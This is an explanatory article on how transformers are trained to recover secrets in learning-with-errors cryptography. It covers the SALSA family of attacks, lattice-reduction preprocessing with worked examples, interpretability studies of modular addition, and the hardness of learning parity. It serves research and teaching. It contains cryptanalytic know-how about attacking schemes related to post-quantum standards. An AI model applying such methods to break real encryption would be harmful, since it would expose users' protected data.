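# How transformers learn to recover secrets in the learning-with-errors problem

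## The learning-with-errors problem and the question it poses for neural networks

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a hidden list of integers from sums that involve them. Each sum has a small random error, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Cryptographers have built encryption on LWE since 2005, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the difficulty of LWE or closely related problems. In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on the noisy sums and then extracted the hidden integers from it. The attack worked on small cases, and later versions worked on larger ones.

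Why it works is less clear. Predicting the sums seems to require arithmetic with wrap-around, which neural networks learn badly. The network may learn that arithmetic anyway, or it may learn something cruder that is enough.

### Noisy sums on a clock

Fix a dimension n and a modulus q. The secret s is a vector of n integers modulo q. An LWE sample is a pair (a, b) in which a is a vector of n random integers between 0 and q-1, and

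b = a·s + e mod q.

Here a·s stands for a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, and e is a small error, usually drawn from a narrow bell curve around zero. Each sample has a new a and a new e but the same s.

If n = 4, q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), then b is the sum of the first and third entries of a plus the error, modulo 17. For a = (12, 5, 9, 3) and an error of 1, the sum is 12 + 9 + 1 = 22, which wraps around to b = 22 - 17 = 5. For a = (3, 8, 4, 14) and an error of -1, the sum is 3 + 4 - 1 = 6, so b = 6 with no wrap-around. An attacker sees both pairs (a, b) but can't tell which one wrapped around.

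Whether a sample wraps depends partly on the range used to represent the numbers. Many researchers prefer -q/2 to q/2, here -8 to 8. In that range, the wrapped sample has a = (-5, 5, -8, 3) and a sum of -12, which still needs 17 added to reach 5, and the other sample still gives 6 directly. But a sample with 16 and 5 in the two positions that enter the sum wraps only in the range 0 to 16, where 21 becomes 4. In the range -8 to 8, 16 is written as -1, so the sum is already 4.

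The search form of LWE is to find s. The decision form is only to distinguish LWE samples from pairs in which b is random. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the current version of the 2005 paper that introduced LWE, showed that the two forms are equivalent, although the decision form looks easier. For secrets made of zeros and ones, the argument is short. An attacker adds a random number to one coordinate of a in every sample and leaves b unchanged. If the secret has a 0 in that coordinate, the pairs are still valid samples; if it has a 1, b no longer fits and the pairs become random. In the example, b = 6 stays correct if any other number replaces the 8, but not if another number replaces the 3. So anyone who can distinguish LWE samples from random pairs can find the secret one coordinate at a time.

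Cryptographers draw secrets from several distributions. A uniform secret has coordinates anywhere from 0 to q-1. A small Gaussian secret has coordinates from a narrow bell curve, rounded to integers. Ternary secrets use only -1, 0 and 1, and binary secrets only 0 and 1. Small entries reduce the computation needed, and some systems also use sparse secrets, in which most coordinates are zero. The number of nonzero coordinates is the Hamming weight h, which is 2 in the example. These restrictions leave fewer possible secrets to search. With n = 4 and q = 17, there are 83,521 uniform secrets, 81 ternary ones, 16 binary ones, and 6 binary ones of weight 2.

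### Why it is hard, and who depends on that

The problem is hard only when the error and the modulus are combined. Without the error, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of cancelling unknowns, recovers s from about n equations. With the error, each cancellation also adds the equations' errors together. Regev worked through the case q = 2. Combining enough equations to isolate one bit of the secret gives a guess whose probability of being right exceeds one half by only an exponentially small amount, so the procedure must be repeated exponentially many times.

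Without the modulus, b = a·s + e is ordinary linear regression, and the wrapped sample in the example would have b = 22. One estimates s by choosing the vector that minimises the sum of the squares of b - a·s, which averages out the errors. The entries of a have a standard deviation of about 4.9, so with errors of size 1, a hundred samples determine each coordinate of s to within about 0.02, and rounding to the nearest integer then recovers s.

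With the modulus restored, the equation becomes b = a·s + e - kq, where k is an unknown whole number that changes from sample to sample. Linear regression no longer works. Suppose the first entry of a is 12. The third entry is equally likely to be any of 17 values, so 12 plus that entry, modulo 17, is too. The same holds for every other value of the first entry. So neither entry is correlated with b on its own, and a least-squares fit returns coefficients near zero everywhere. Only the two entries together carry information about b. For a binary secret with h ones, a solver has to consider all h corresponding coordinates jointly. Wenger and colleagues describe the task as linear regression on an n-dimensional torus.

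That cancellation is exact only when the entries of a are uniform. When they are small, most sums do not wrap around the modulus, so single coordinates correlate with b again. The later attacks prepare their training data with lattice reduction, which makes the entries smaller.

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors, which form a regular, usually skewed grid of points. Finding the nonzero point closest to the origin is easy by eye in two dimensions, but the best exact algorithms take time exponential in n. Regev proved that an efficient method for LWE with errors of size above about 2√n would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short-vector problems on every lattice, including the hardest. In *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors*, Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues (2013) proved a version in which the resulting algorithm is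 classical, but their proof relates LWE in dimension n to lattices of dimension only √n. They also showed that uniformly random binary secrets are as hard to recover as general ones if the dimension grows by a factor of log₂ q. None of these results covers the very sparse secrets that transformers have recovered, and most of the early experiments used errors of size 3, which is below Regev's bound.

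Plain LWE needs large keys, so most deployed systems use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which replace the random numbers with polynomials. The US standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA) are based on Module-LWE. According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), web browsers, Signal, iMessage and SSH use ML-KEM. FrodoKEM uses plain LWE, so the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, calls it the more conservative choice, as Cornelißen reports in *KI und Kryptografie* (2026). Sparse secrets occur in homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In the HEAAN scheme, the secret has 64 nonzero coordinates out of 32,768.

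The structured versions lost some of their theoretical support in late November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves certain forms of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm still needs far more computation than older attacks to break the deployed standards, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, expects the field to fall back on generic LWE. The algorithm is a mathematical result, not something a network learned from LWE samples. The attacks that do train on samples make little or no use of the algebraic structure and mostly target plain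 LWE. Plain LWE is still a relevant target, since the designers of Kyber, from which ML-KEM descends, also estimated its security by treating it as plain LWE, in a passage quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026).

### What a transformer does with a sample

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. With q = 17, each coordinate can be one token, so the transformer reads the wrapped sample as 12, 5, 9, 3. (Wenger and colleagues wrote larger numbers as digits in base 81.) Tokens are only labels, so the network has to learn from data that 12 is one more than 11 and that 16 and 0 are adjacent modulo 17.

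The network replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding, and adds another learned vector, the positional embedding, for the token's position in the sequence. Position matters because a 12 counts towards b in first position but not in second.

The attention step then computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A useful pattern for the example would put heavy weight on positions one and three and almost none on two and four. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward step together make up a layer, and the network stacks several layers. Addition is easy to build from weighted averages, but reduction modulo 17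 has to come from the embeddings and the nonlinear parts.

The network outputs a probability for each possible token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. It is about 2.83 if the network assigns equal probability to 17 values, and zero if it assigns a probability of 1 to the correct one. Training adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends only on the correct token's probability, wrong answers get no credit for being close. If b is 5, shifting probability from 13 to 4 does not reduce the loss. Some of the models have an encoder that reads a and a decoder that writes b digit by digit. Encoder-only models have no decoder and produce b directly from the encoder's output.

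### Train, query, check

The basic experiment fixes one secret, s, for the whole of training. The network receives a as input and b as the target millions of times, but never receives s. Because s is constant, the network stores anything it learns about s in its weights, and each new secret requires a new training run.

Wenger and colleagues used q = 251, errors with a standard deviation of 3, and binary secrets. For secrets with three entries equal to 1, recovery at n = 30 took about 2 million samples and 1.2 hours on two graphics processors. At n = 128, it took about 5 million samples and 46 hours. They generated the data in the Ring-LWE form and noted that its extra structure may have helped.

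To extract the secret, one queries the trained network with chosen inputs, the simplest of which are zero except for one large entry. In the example, the network should output a value near 9 for (9, 0, 0, 0) and near 0 for (0, 9, 0, 0), which shows that the secret's first entry is 1 and its second is 0.

A guessed secret s is easy to check without the network by subtracting a·s from b and seeing whether only small errors remain. On the two worked samples, the true secret leaves 1 and -1, while the wrong guess (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves 5 and -5. At q = 251, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3 for the right secret and about 72.5 for a wrong one.

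The secret can be recovered before the network becomes good at its task. Wenger and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a tenth of q of the true b, which random guessing achieves 20% of the time. In their runs, the loss stayed flat for a while and then began to fall. They usually recovered the full secret within one or two epochs (rounds of training) of that point, long before accuracy was high. Meta AI's announcement, *Using AI to find post-quantum cryptography’s vulnerabilities* (2022), treated it as a key finding that in most cases the model only has to begin to learn for the secret to be recovered.

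The first results were modest as codebreaking. There are only 341,376 binary secrets of weight 3 in dimension 128, and an ordinary program can check them all in seconds. Wenger and colleagues presented the method as new and did not claim it was fast. The result is interesting because a general-purpose network made any progress on data in which no single coordinate correlates with the answer.

### Modular algorithm or shortcut

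*TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) states the premise of these attacks, which is that a model predicting b better than chance must have implicitly learned something about s. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify what the model has learned. Learning which coordinates matter is different from learning how to combine them modulo q, and the single-entry queries test only for the first. With a binary secret, these queries never wrap around modulo q, so a network that could not reduce a sum modulo q would still answer them correctly.

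One hypothesis is that the network learns a modular algorithm that computes a·s modulo q for any a, for instance by treating numbers as angles and adding them around a circle. The other is that it learns a shortcut that gives useful answers on the training data without computing the modular sum in general. The obvious candidate for such a shortcut is adding the right coordinates of a as ordinary numbers and ignoring the modulus.

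The two should differ first of all in their mistakes. A network with the modular algorithm handles both worked samples equally well, and goes on doing so when a comes from a different distribution. A network that merely adds gets the unwrapped sample right and the wrapped one wrong, so its accuracy should level off near the share of samples that do not wrap. For uniform entries written from 0 to 16, and leaving out the error, that share is 53% for weight 2, 20% for weight 3 and 6% for weight 4. Written from -8 to 8, it is 75%, 67% and 60%. (Least squares misses even a rule that is right three times in four, because the wrapped samples are off by 17 and cancel the correlation exactly.)

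The two explanations also predict different patterns in which secrets the network recovers. If it has learned the modular algorithm, two secrets of equal weight should be about equally hard to recover, and the size of the entries of a should matter little. If it relies on the shortcut, it should recover secrets that cause few wrap-arounds first, and smaller entries in a should let it recover denser secrets. Wenger and colleagues already suspected that wrapping was the obstacle, and they recovered much denser secrets when they restricted the range of the entries. This result is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't establish it, because data with few wrap-arounds might also make it easier for a network to start learning the modular algorithm. A network could also do something in between, such as handling one wrap-around but failing at two.

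The remaining evidence is inside the network. A modular algorithm needs some internal quantity that depends only on the sum's remainder, so that totals of 5 and 22 produce the same state. The shortcut should instead produce a quantity that keeps growing with the ordinary sum. Researchers can look for either quantity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors, and then alter those vectors or the weights to see whether the predictions change. Finding the secret in the weights would not distinguish the hypotheses, because under both the network has to store which coordinates count.

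## What transformers learn of modular arithmetic

Before adding noise, Wenger and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn b = a·s mod q for a fixed s. They trained small models, each with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, until accuracy reached 95% or stopped improving. Later work has gone far beyond these 2022 results, but the pattern of successes and failures is still informative.

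### Multiplying by a hidden number

With n = 1, the network only has to multiply one number by a secret constant modulo q. The models learned this for moduli up to 22 bits (about 3.6 million), and a few runs with other settings reached 23 to 25 bits. In the number bases that worked best, training took 10q to 50q examples.

Since a has only q possible values, each value appears about ten times in 10q examples. Wenger and colleagues pointed out that memorising q values is enough to solve the task, so the network's success is weak evidence that it found a rule.

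Two details suggest that the network did more than memorise. Its loss fell in steps, which Wenger and colleagues read as a sign that it first learned products with few wrap-arounds. The base in which numbers were written also mattered more than one would expect of a lookup table. With s = 728, models using base 3 or 7 managed 21-bit moduli, while those using base 2 or 5 stopped at 18 bits or fewer. The number 728 is a multiple of 7 and one less than 3⁶. With s = 729, which is 3⁶, bases 3, 9, 27 and 729 reached 24 or 25 bits, and all but one of the other bases stopped at 20 or fewer. Multiplying by 729 in base 3 moves the digits six places to the left, so the network may have learned this shift. Wenger and colleagues speculated that an attacker could learn about a secret's prime factors by comparing bases. Those factors explain only part of the effect, and the researchers had no explanation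 for the rest.

With two coordinates and a general integer secret, accuracy was above 90% for q = 251, 367 and 967 but only 30% for q = 1,471. In higher dimensions every model failed. Larger models needed fewer examples but did not solve harder problems. There are 935,089 possible inputs for q = 967 and about 2.2 million for q = 1,471, so accuracy fell at roughly the same number of distinct inputs as in one dimension, as one would expect if the models were mostly memorising.

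With binary secrets, the models exceeded 99.5% accuracy at n = 4 for moduli of up to 29 bits, and 85% at n = 6 and 8 for moduli of up to 22 bits. Memorising can't explain this, because four 29-bit numbers have about 2¹¹⁶ possible combinations. But the arithmetic is much easier than with general secrets. With a binary secret in four dimensions, the network adds at most four numbers and subtracts q at most three times, whereas with a general secret in two dimensions it may have to subtract q almost 2q times. So these models could correct for a few wrap-arounds, but their accuracy fell as the sums got longer.

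### Adding two numbers as rotations

These experiments measured only the network's answers, but for sums of two numbers, researchers have also worked out how a network computes them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking.

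The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/q. The embedding turns each input x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For inputs x and y, the attention and feed-forward steps then compute

cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)·cos(wy) - sin(wx)·sin(wy)

sin(w(x + y)) = sin(wx)·cos(wy) + cos(wx)·sin(wy).

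These are the coordinates of the point reached by rotating through both angles. A full turn changes nothing, so x + y and x + y - q give the same point, and the network never has to work out whether the sum wrapped around. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(x + y - c)) = cos(w(x + y))·cos(wc) + sin(w(x + y))·sin(wc).

The score is 1 when c is the correct remainder and lower for every other candidate.

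For example, when q = 17 and k = 1, each unit is 21.2 degrees, so 12 and 9 have angles of 254.1 and 190.6 degrees. To add them, the first two formulas give a cosine of 0.09 and a sine of 0.996, which is the point at 84.7 degrees, or four units. So 4 scores 1, which matches the correct answer, since 12 + 9 = 21 and 21 - 17 = 4.

The neighbouring candidate 5 scores 0.93, close to the correct answer's 1, and the gap shrinks as q grows. The network widened the gap by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about -2.

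Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the network's internal values and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the last layer reads the result raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

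Some networks add correctly by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention weights, which made it harder to multiply inputs together, and it learned a method they call the Pizza. This method takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(x + y)/2, so its direction identifies the sum, and a network can find the sum using absolute values instead of products.

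The method gets almost no signal from two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(x - y)/2)|. With q = 17, this distance is 0.85 for 12 and 9, but only 0.09 for 12 and 4. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the second network's outputs. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With only one circle left in its embedding, the network got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%.

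Both methods are modular algorithms, and neither makes the mistakes that a network ignoring the modulus would make. The Pizza's errors depend on the difference between the two inputs, not on whether their sum wraps around the modulus. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the task to sums of up to five numbers. Grokking still occurred but weakened as the number of inputs rose.

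### Why long sums are harder

A sum of two numbers between 0 and q-1 wraps around the modulus q at most once, while a sum of N such numbers wraps about N/2 times on average. For N = 128, that is about 64 times, with a standard deviation of about three. The network has to either get this count exactly right or use a method that doesn't need it.

Rotation avoids the count, but it also gets harder with more terms. The cosine of a sum of N angles expands into 2ᴺ⁻¹ products of N factors each, which means two products for two angles and 32,768 for sixteen. A deeper network could rotate in stages, but computing a partial sum does nothing by itself to reduce the loss, because a partial sum of uniform numbers, like a single coordinate, is uncorrelated with the answer.

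*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains why gradient-based training has difficulty learning parity. A parity function gives whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of n bits is even or odd, which is a modular sum with q = 2. Training uses the gradient to find the direction of change in the weights that reduces the loss fastest. The paper shows that this direction hardly depends on which subset is hidden.

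Gradient methods have trouble learning the parity of a hidden subset of n bits because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is a correlation between the parity and a function of the input fixed by the current weights. No such function can correlate well with many parities, because its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to at most its own average square. The average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ of that amount. For n = 30 that is about one part in a billion, far less than the random variation in a gradient estimated from samples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that gradient methods need exponentially many steps, however large the network. They reached the same conclusion for periodic functions of a weighted sum, which is the form of LWE.

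Sparse secrets are less difficult to learn. If the subset is known to have h members, the same argument gives a share of one over the number of subsets of that size. For h = 3 and n = 128, the share is 1/341,376, which is small but leaves some signal for training to use.

The result does not prove that training must fail. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, and a carefully chosen starting network might let ordinary training learn parities efficiently. Nobody starts from such a network in practice, so the result is still a good guide to what ordinary training will do.

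LWE with q = 2 is noisy parity. The vector a is a string of bits, the secret selects some of them, and b is their parity, which the error flips in a fraction of the samples. A larger modulus does not remove the underlying problem as long as the entries of a are uniform, but one can train on data where they are not.

### Mixing in easier sums

In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) added vectors with many zeros to the training data. They drew the number of nonzero entries in each training vector, m, with probability proportional to 1/√(N - m + 1), where N is the vector's length. Most vectors had nearly all nonzero entries, but a useful minority had only a few. The test vectors were sampled uniformly. The models were four-layer encoder-only transformers with an angular embedding, so the output was a point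 in the plane whose angle represented the answer.

Saxena and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss to keep the network from getting stuck at the centre of the circle. The centre represents no number, but outputting it minimises the squared error of a network that cannot yet predict anything. The penalty is 10⁻⁴·(r² + 1/r²), where r is the output's distance from the centre. It is smallest at r = 1 and becomes infinite at the centre.

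For sixteen numbers modulo 257, a network trained on uniform data got 1.2% of its answers within 0.5% of q, no better than guessing. The new data raised this to 99.8%. With 128 numbers, the figure was 96.1% modulo 257 and 93.3% modulo 974,269. The 0.5% tolerance allows an error of 1 when q = 257 and 4,871 when q = 974,269. In both cases the network is estimating an angle to within 1.8 degrees, which explains why the size of q makes so little difference.

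Most of the improvement came from the custom data. For sums of 16 and 32 numbers, the penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The custom data also slowed the growth in the number of training examples needed as sums got longer. At q = 3,329 and with the same settings, sums of six numbers took 4.5 million examples with uniform data and 4.1 million with custom data. Sums of fifteen took 51 million with uniform data and 8 million with custom data. For sums of eighteen, training on uniform data never succeeded, while training on custom data took 9 million examples.

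Zeros seem to help because they leave fewer entries that vary, rather than because they reduce the number of wrap-arounds. Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number, such as 160 for q = 257. Those sums are larger on average than sums of uniform numbers, so they wrap at least as often. A vector with one varying entry lets the network learn what a single number does to the answer, which uniform data never shows. In a run with 64 numbers, the network learned vectors with few nonzero entries first and those with more nonzero entries later. The same approach worked for parity. On strings of 256 bits, accuracy was 50.2% after training only at full length and 99.4% after training on a mixture of lengths.

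These models learned a modular computation in a meaningful sense, since a sum of sixteen uniform numbers wraps around the modulus about eight times and ordinary addition would not give 99.8% accuracy. But the task has no secret, and every coordinate counts, so the network doesn't have to find out which ones matter. An LWE attacker also cannot choose the vectors a, and so cannot request ones that are mostly zero.

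Saxena and colleagues tried the problem with a secret but without the error. For binary secrets of weight 6 in dimension 64, they succeeded in three or four of 20 runs at each modulus, and in none without the penalty. In dimension 256, the highest weight at which they succeeded was 4, in two or three of 20 runs. They describe the secrets as twice as hard as those in earlier attacks, which in effect summed at most three terms. But the problems in the earlier attacks included errors, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

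### A second label with a larger modulus

A network trained on sparse vectors and tested on full ones spends much of its training on inputs unlike those in the test. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs uniform and made the labels easier. With probability r, the network had to give the sum modulo Kq rather than modulo q. They tried K from 4 to 9 and r from 0.1 to 0.4. The inputs stay below q, so the sum wraps around the larger modulus only about 1/K times as often. With K = 5 and r = 0.4, the average number of wraps falls to 68% of the usual number, close to the two-thirds that the sparse vectors give.

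The method needs much less data than the sparse method. For 128 numbers modulo q = 974,269 and a million examples, 97.0% of its answers were off by no more than 5% of q, compared with 9.5% for the sparse method, which is what guessing would give. The sparse method needed ten million examples to reach 93.9%. For 16 numbers modulo 257 and 100,000 examples, the method got 93.0% of answers exactly right, and the sparse method got 11.8%.

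Kikuchi and colleagues also found the sparse method fragile. For eight numbers modulo 97, removing the constant (bias) terms from the network's layers cut the sparse method's accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%, while their own auxiliary-modulus method stayed near 90%. But neither method was better under all settings. In the same set of tests, one configuration with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave 98.5% accuracy with the sparse method and only 14.2% with the auxiliary modulus.

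For LWE, the larger obstacle is that an attacker can't produce the training labels. Computing a sum modulo Kq requires knowing how many times it wrapped around q. Kikuchi and colleagues stored that number with each training example, but an LWE attacker has only b. If the attacker knew the number of wraps, ordinary linear regression would find the secret without a transformer. The experiments support the view that wrap-arounds make modular sums hard to learn, but they do not give an attacker a usable method.

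### Noise in the inputs

All these networks trained on exact sums. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied what transformers learn from noisy inputs. They computed a label from a clean string of bits, flipped each bit with some probability, and trained the network to predict the label from the corrupted string. Then they tested it on clean strings.

Transformers learned the majority vote of three or five hidden bits, and the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. They also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, although many runs failed. On random functions of five to eight hidden bits, transformers usually failed the clean test, though their predictions on noisy strings were close to the best possible.

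Peters and colleagues explain this by a bias towards functions of low sensitivity, those whose value rarely changes when one input bit flips. When inputs are noisy, the best available prediction is often a smoother function than the true one, and the network learns that function instead. To separate this effect of noise from the bias itself, they built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one did almost equally well on noisy data. The transformers settled on the less sensitive one. Adding a loss term that penalised low sensitivity let the transformers find the true function, but only when the strength of the penalty was within a narrow range.

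In LWE, the attacker sees a exactly, and the error is in b. Because the error is symmetric around zero, a·s mod q is still the best prediction, and no smoother function does better. Even noise in a would do less damage than with a random function, because a·s is linear in a. Changing a by a small vector u changes a·s by u·s, which amounts to an extra error in b. Noise in the input bits of a parity likewise turns the task into ordinary noisy parity. If the parity depends on four bits and each flips with probability 10%, the label disagrees with the parity of the corrupted bits in 30% of samples. Transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions is still a handicap, since flipping any bit the parity depends on always changes it.

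## Turning a few intercepted samples into training data

The original SALSA attack assumed that an attacker had about four million samples made with the same secret. An eavesdropper is unlikely to collect that many, and can't choose easier ones. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack, PICANTE, that starts from 4n samples (1,400 in dimension n = 350) and uses lattice reduction to turn them into about four million samples with smaller entries, which are easier to learn from.

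### Drawing subsets

The simplest way to make new samples is to add old ones together, but this also adds their errors. In dimension 256, randomly adding or subtracting all 1,024 samples would produce an error about 32 times the original size, and the new sample's entries would be no smaller than those of the original samples.

PICANTE instead picks n of the 4n samples at random and stacks them into an n × n matrix A, with the matching values of b in a column. Copying samples adds no error, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible subsets for n = 80. Lattice reduction then turns each matrix into about 2n new samples, so around 8,300 matrices are enough for a training set in dimension 256. Different subsets often share rows, but their reduced samples are almost never the same. Li and colleagues found one duplicate among 50,000 samples at n = 80, and none among four million at n = 150 or above.

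The new samples add no information about the secret beyond what the original 4n contain. But the original samples already determine the secret, since they are enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one. Reusing them also did no visible harm. Across five dimensions from 80 to 300, PICANTE recovered secrets with Hamming weights up to 9, 13, 22, 31 and 33, compared with 9, 12, 21, 32 and 32 using 2.2 million independent samples reduced in the same way.

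### Two samples by hand

The two samples from the earlier example, with q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), show what reduction does. With values mod 17 written as integers from -8 to 8, the first sample has a = (-5, 5, -8, 3), b = 5 and an error of 1. The second has a = (3, 8, 4, -3), b = 6 and an error of -1.

Adding twice the second vector to the first gives (1, 21, 0, -3), and 21 wraps around to 4. Doing the same with the b values gives 5 + 12 = 17, which wraps around to 0. The new sample is therefore a = (1, 4, 0, -3) and b = 0. It is valid for the same secret: the first and third entries add up to 1, so the error is 0 - 1 = -1, which matches the combined old errors, 1 + 2·(-1) = -1. The new vector has length 5.1, while the original two had lengths 11.1 and 9.9.

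Other combinations also shorten the vectors:

| Combination | New a | New b | New error | Squared length of a | Typical growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first + second | (-2, -4, -4, 0) | -6 | 0 | 36 | 1.4 times |
| first + 2 × second | (1, 4, 0, -3) | 0 | -1 | 26 | 2.2 times |
| 3 × first - 2 × second | (-4, -1, 2, -2) | 3 | 5 | 25 | 3.6 times |

The errors partly cancel in the first two rows by luck. An attacker can't see the errors, so can't look for combinations where they cancel, but does know the multipliers. If the errors are independent and of similar size, multipliers r₁ and r₂ typically enlarge them by a factor of √(r₁² + r₂²), shown in the last column.

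The third combination is a poor choice because its vector is barely shorter than the second one's and its error is typically 60% larger. To avoid such choices, one can add a penalty of ω²(r₁² + r₂²) to the squared length and choose the combination with the lowest total. With ω = 0, the third combination has the lowest total. With ω = 1, the totals are 38, 31 and 38, so the second is chosen. With ω = 2, they are 44, 46 and 77, so the first is chosen. A larger ω gives smaller errors but longer vectors.

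### The general procedure

With hundreds of samples there are far too many combinations to compare, so PICANTE gives the problem to a lattice reduction algorithm. It builds a matrix with 2n rows:

[ ωI  A ]

[ 0  qI ]

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let R contain the whole-number multipliers for the upper rows and C those for the lower rows. The combined rows are then

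[ ωR  RA + qC ].

The algorithm looks for R and C that make these rows short. The right half contains the new vectors a, and adding qC just wraps their entries around the modulus. The left half penalizes large multipliers.

The attacker then applies the same R to b. Since b = As + e mod q,

Rb = R(As + e) = (RA)s + Re mod q.

Each row of (RA, Rb) is therefore an LWE sample with the same secret, smaller entries and a new error, given by the matching entry of Re. The attacker can compute these rows without knowing s or e. If the original errors have standard deviation σ, a row r of R produces an error with standard deviation σ times the Euclidean length of r.

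The oldest practical reduction algorithm, LLL, works on pairs of vectors, subtracting multiples of one from the other and swapping them when that helps. BKZ works on larger blocks and finds shorter vectors, but its running time grows exponentially with the block size. PICANTE used small blocks of 14 to 20, which are enough because the attack needs many fairly short vectors rather than the shortest one in the lattice.

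How much error is acceptable depends on q. *SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) used ω = 10 and could recover secrets if the norm of R stayed below 0.09q. For an original error of size 3, a row of that length gives an error of about 0.27q, close to the standard deviation of a completely random number modulo q, which is 0.29q. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) also settled on ω = 10 for errors of size 3, but ω = 4 was enough for the smaller errors used in Kyber.

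The reduced samples are very noisy. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured errors after reduction whose standard deviation was 70% to 90% of that of a random number modulo q. The 90% figure is for n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus. With q = 842,779, a common choice at that size, the error has grown about 73,000-fold. If the errors follow a bell curve wrapped around the modulus, about 60% of them are within q/4 of zero, compared with 50% for pure noise. So even a network that computed a·s mod q perfectly would often be far from the b in its training data. The attacker keeps the original samples, whose errors are still small, to check guesses of the secret.

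### Faster reduction

The usual measure of success is the reduction factor, which is the standard deviation of the entries of a after reduction divided by their standard deviation before. Lower is better. In *SALSA VERDE*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023) improved PICANTE's procedure in several steps and measured each one at n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus.

PICANTE's procedure reached a factor of 0.53 and took 338 CPU-hours per matrix. Moving the rows that contain only q to the top of the matrix lowered the factor to 0.47 and the time to 136 hours. The new order also allowed less precise arithmetic, which cut the time to 24 hours. Because it produced smaller multipliers too, ω could be lowered from 15 to 10, which reduced the factor to 0.43 but raised the time to 38 hours. Finally, VERDE alternated an improved version of BKZ with a faster algorithm, enlarged the blocks only as reduction progressed,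 and stopped early. This kept the factor at 0.43 and cut the time to 7.5 hours, 45 times faster than PICANTE.

Stevens and colleagues then added flatter, a newer algorithm that gives results comparable to LLL's but runs much faster because it manages numerical precision better. For n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, the time to reach a factor of 0.41 fell from about 350 CPU-hours per matrix to 13.1, which they describe as a 25-fold speed-up. Adding flatter also made n = 1,024 feasible. At that size, the improved BKZ had not completed a single pass in three days, while the new combination reached a factor of 0.70 in 26 hours with a 50-bit modulus. They noted that flatter did not improve the final quality of the reduction.

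### Longer reduction, denser secrets

For n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, Li and colleagues ran VERDE's reduction for up to 35 days and trained networks on the results at several stages, using the same matrices throughout. The last three columns show the largest number of nonzero coordinates in any secret they recovered. For the Gaussian secrets, they recovered the positions of the nonzero coordinates but not their values.

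| Days of reduction | Reduction factor | Binary secrets | Ternary secrets | Gaussian secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.519 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 28 | 29 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.423 | 40 | 35 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| 28 | 0.343 | 55 | 53 | 16 |
| 35 | 0.323 | 63 | 60 | 16 |

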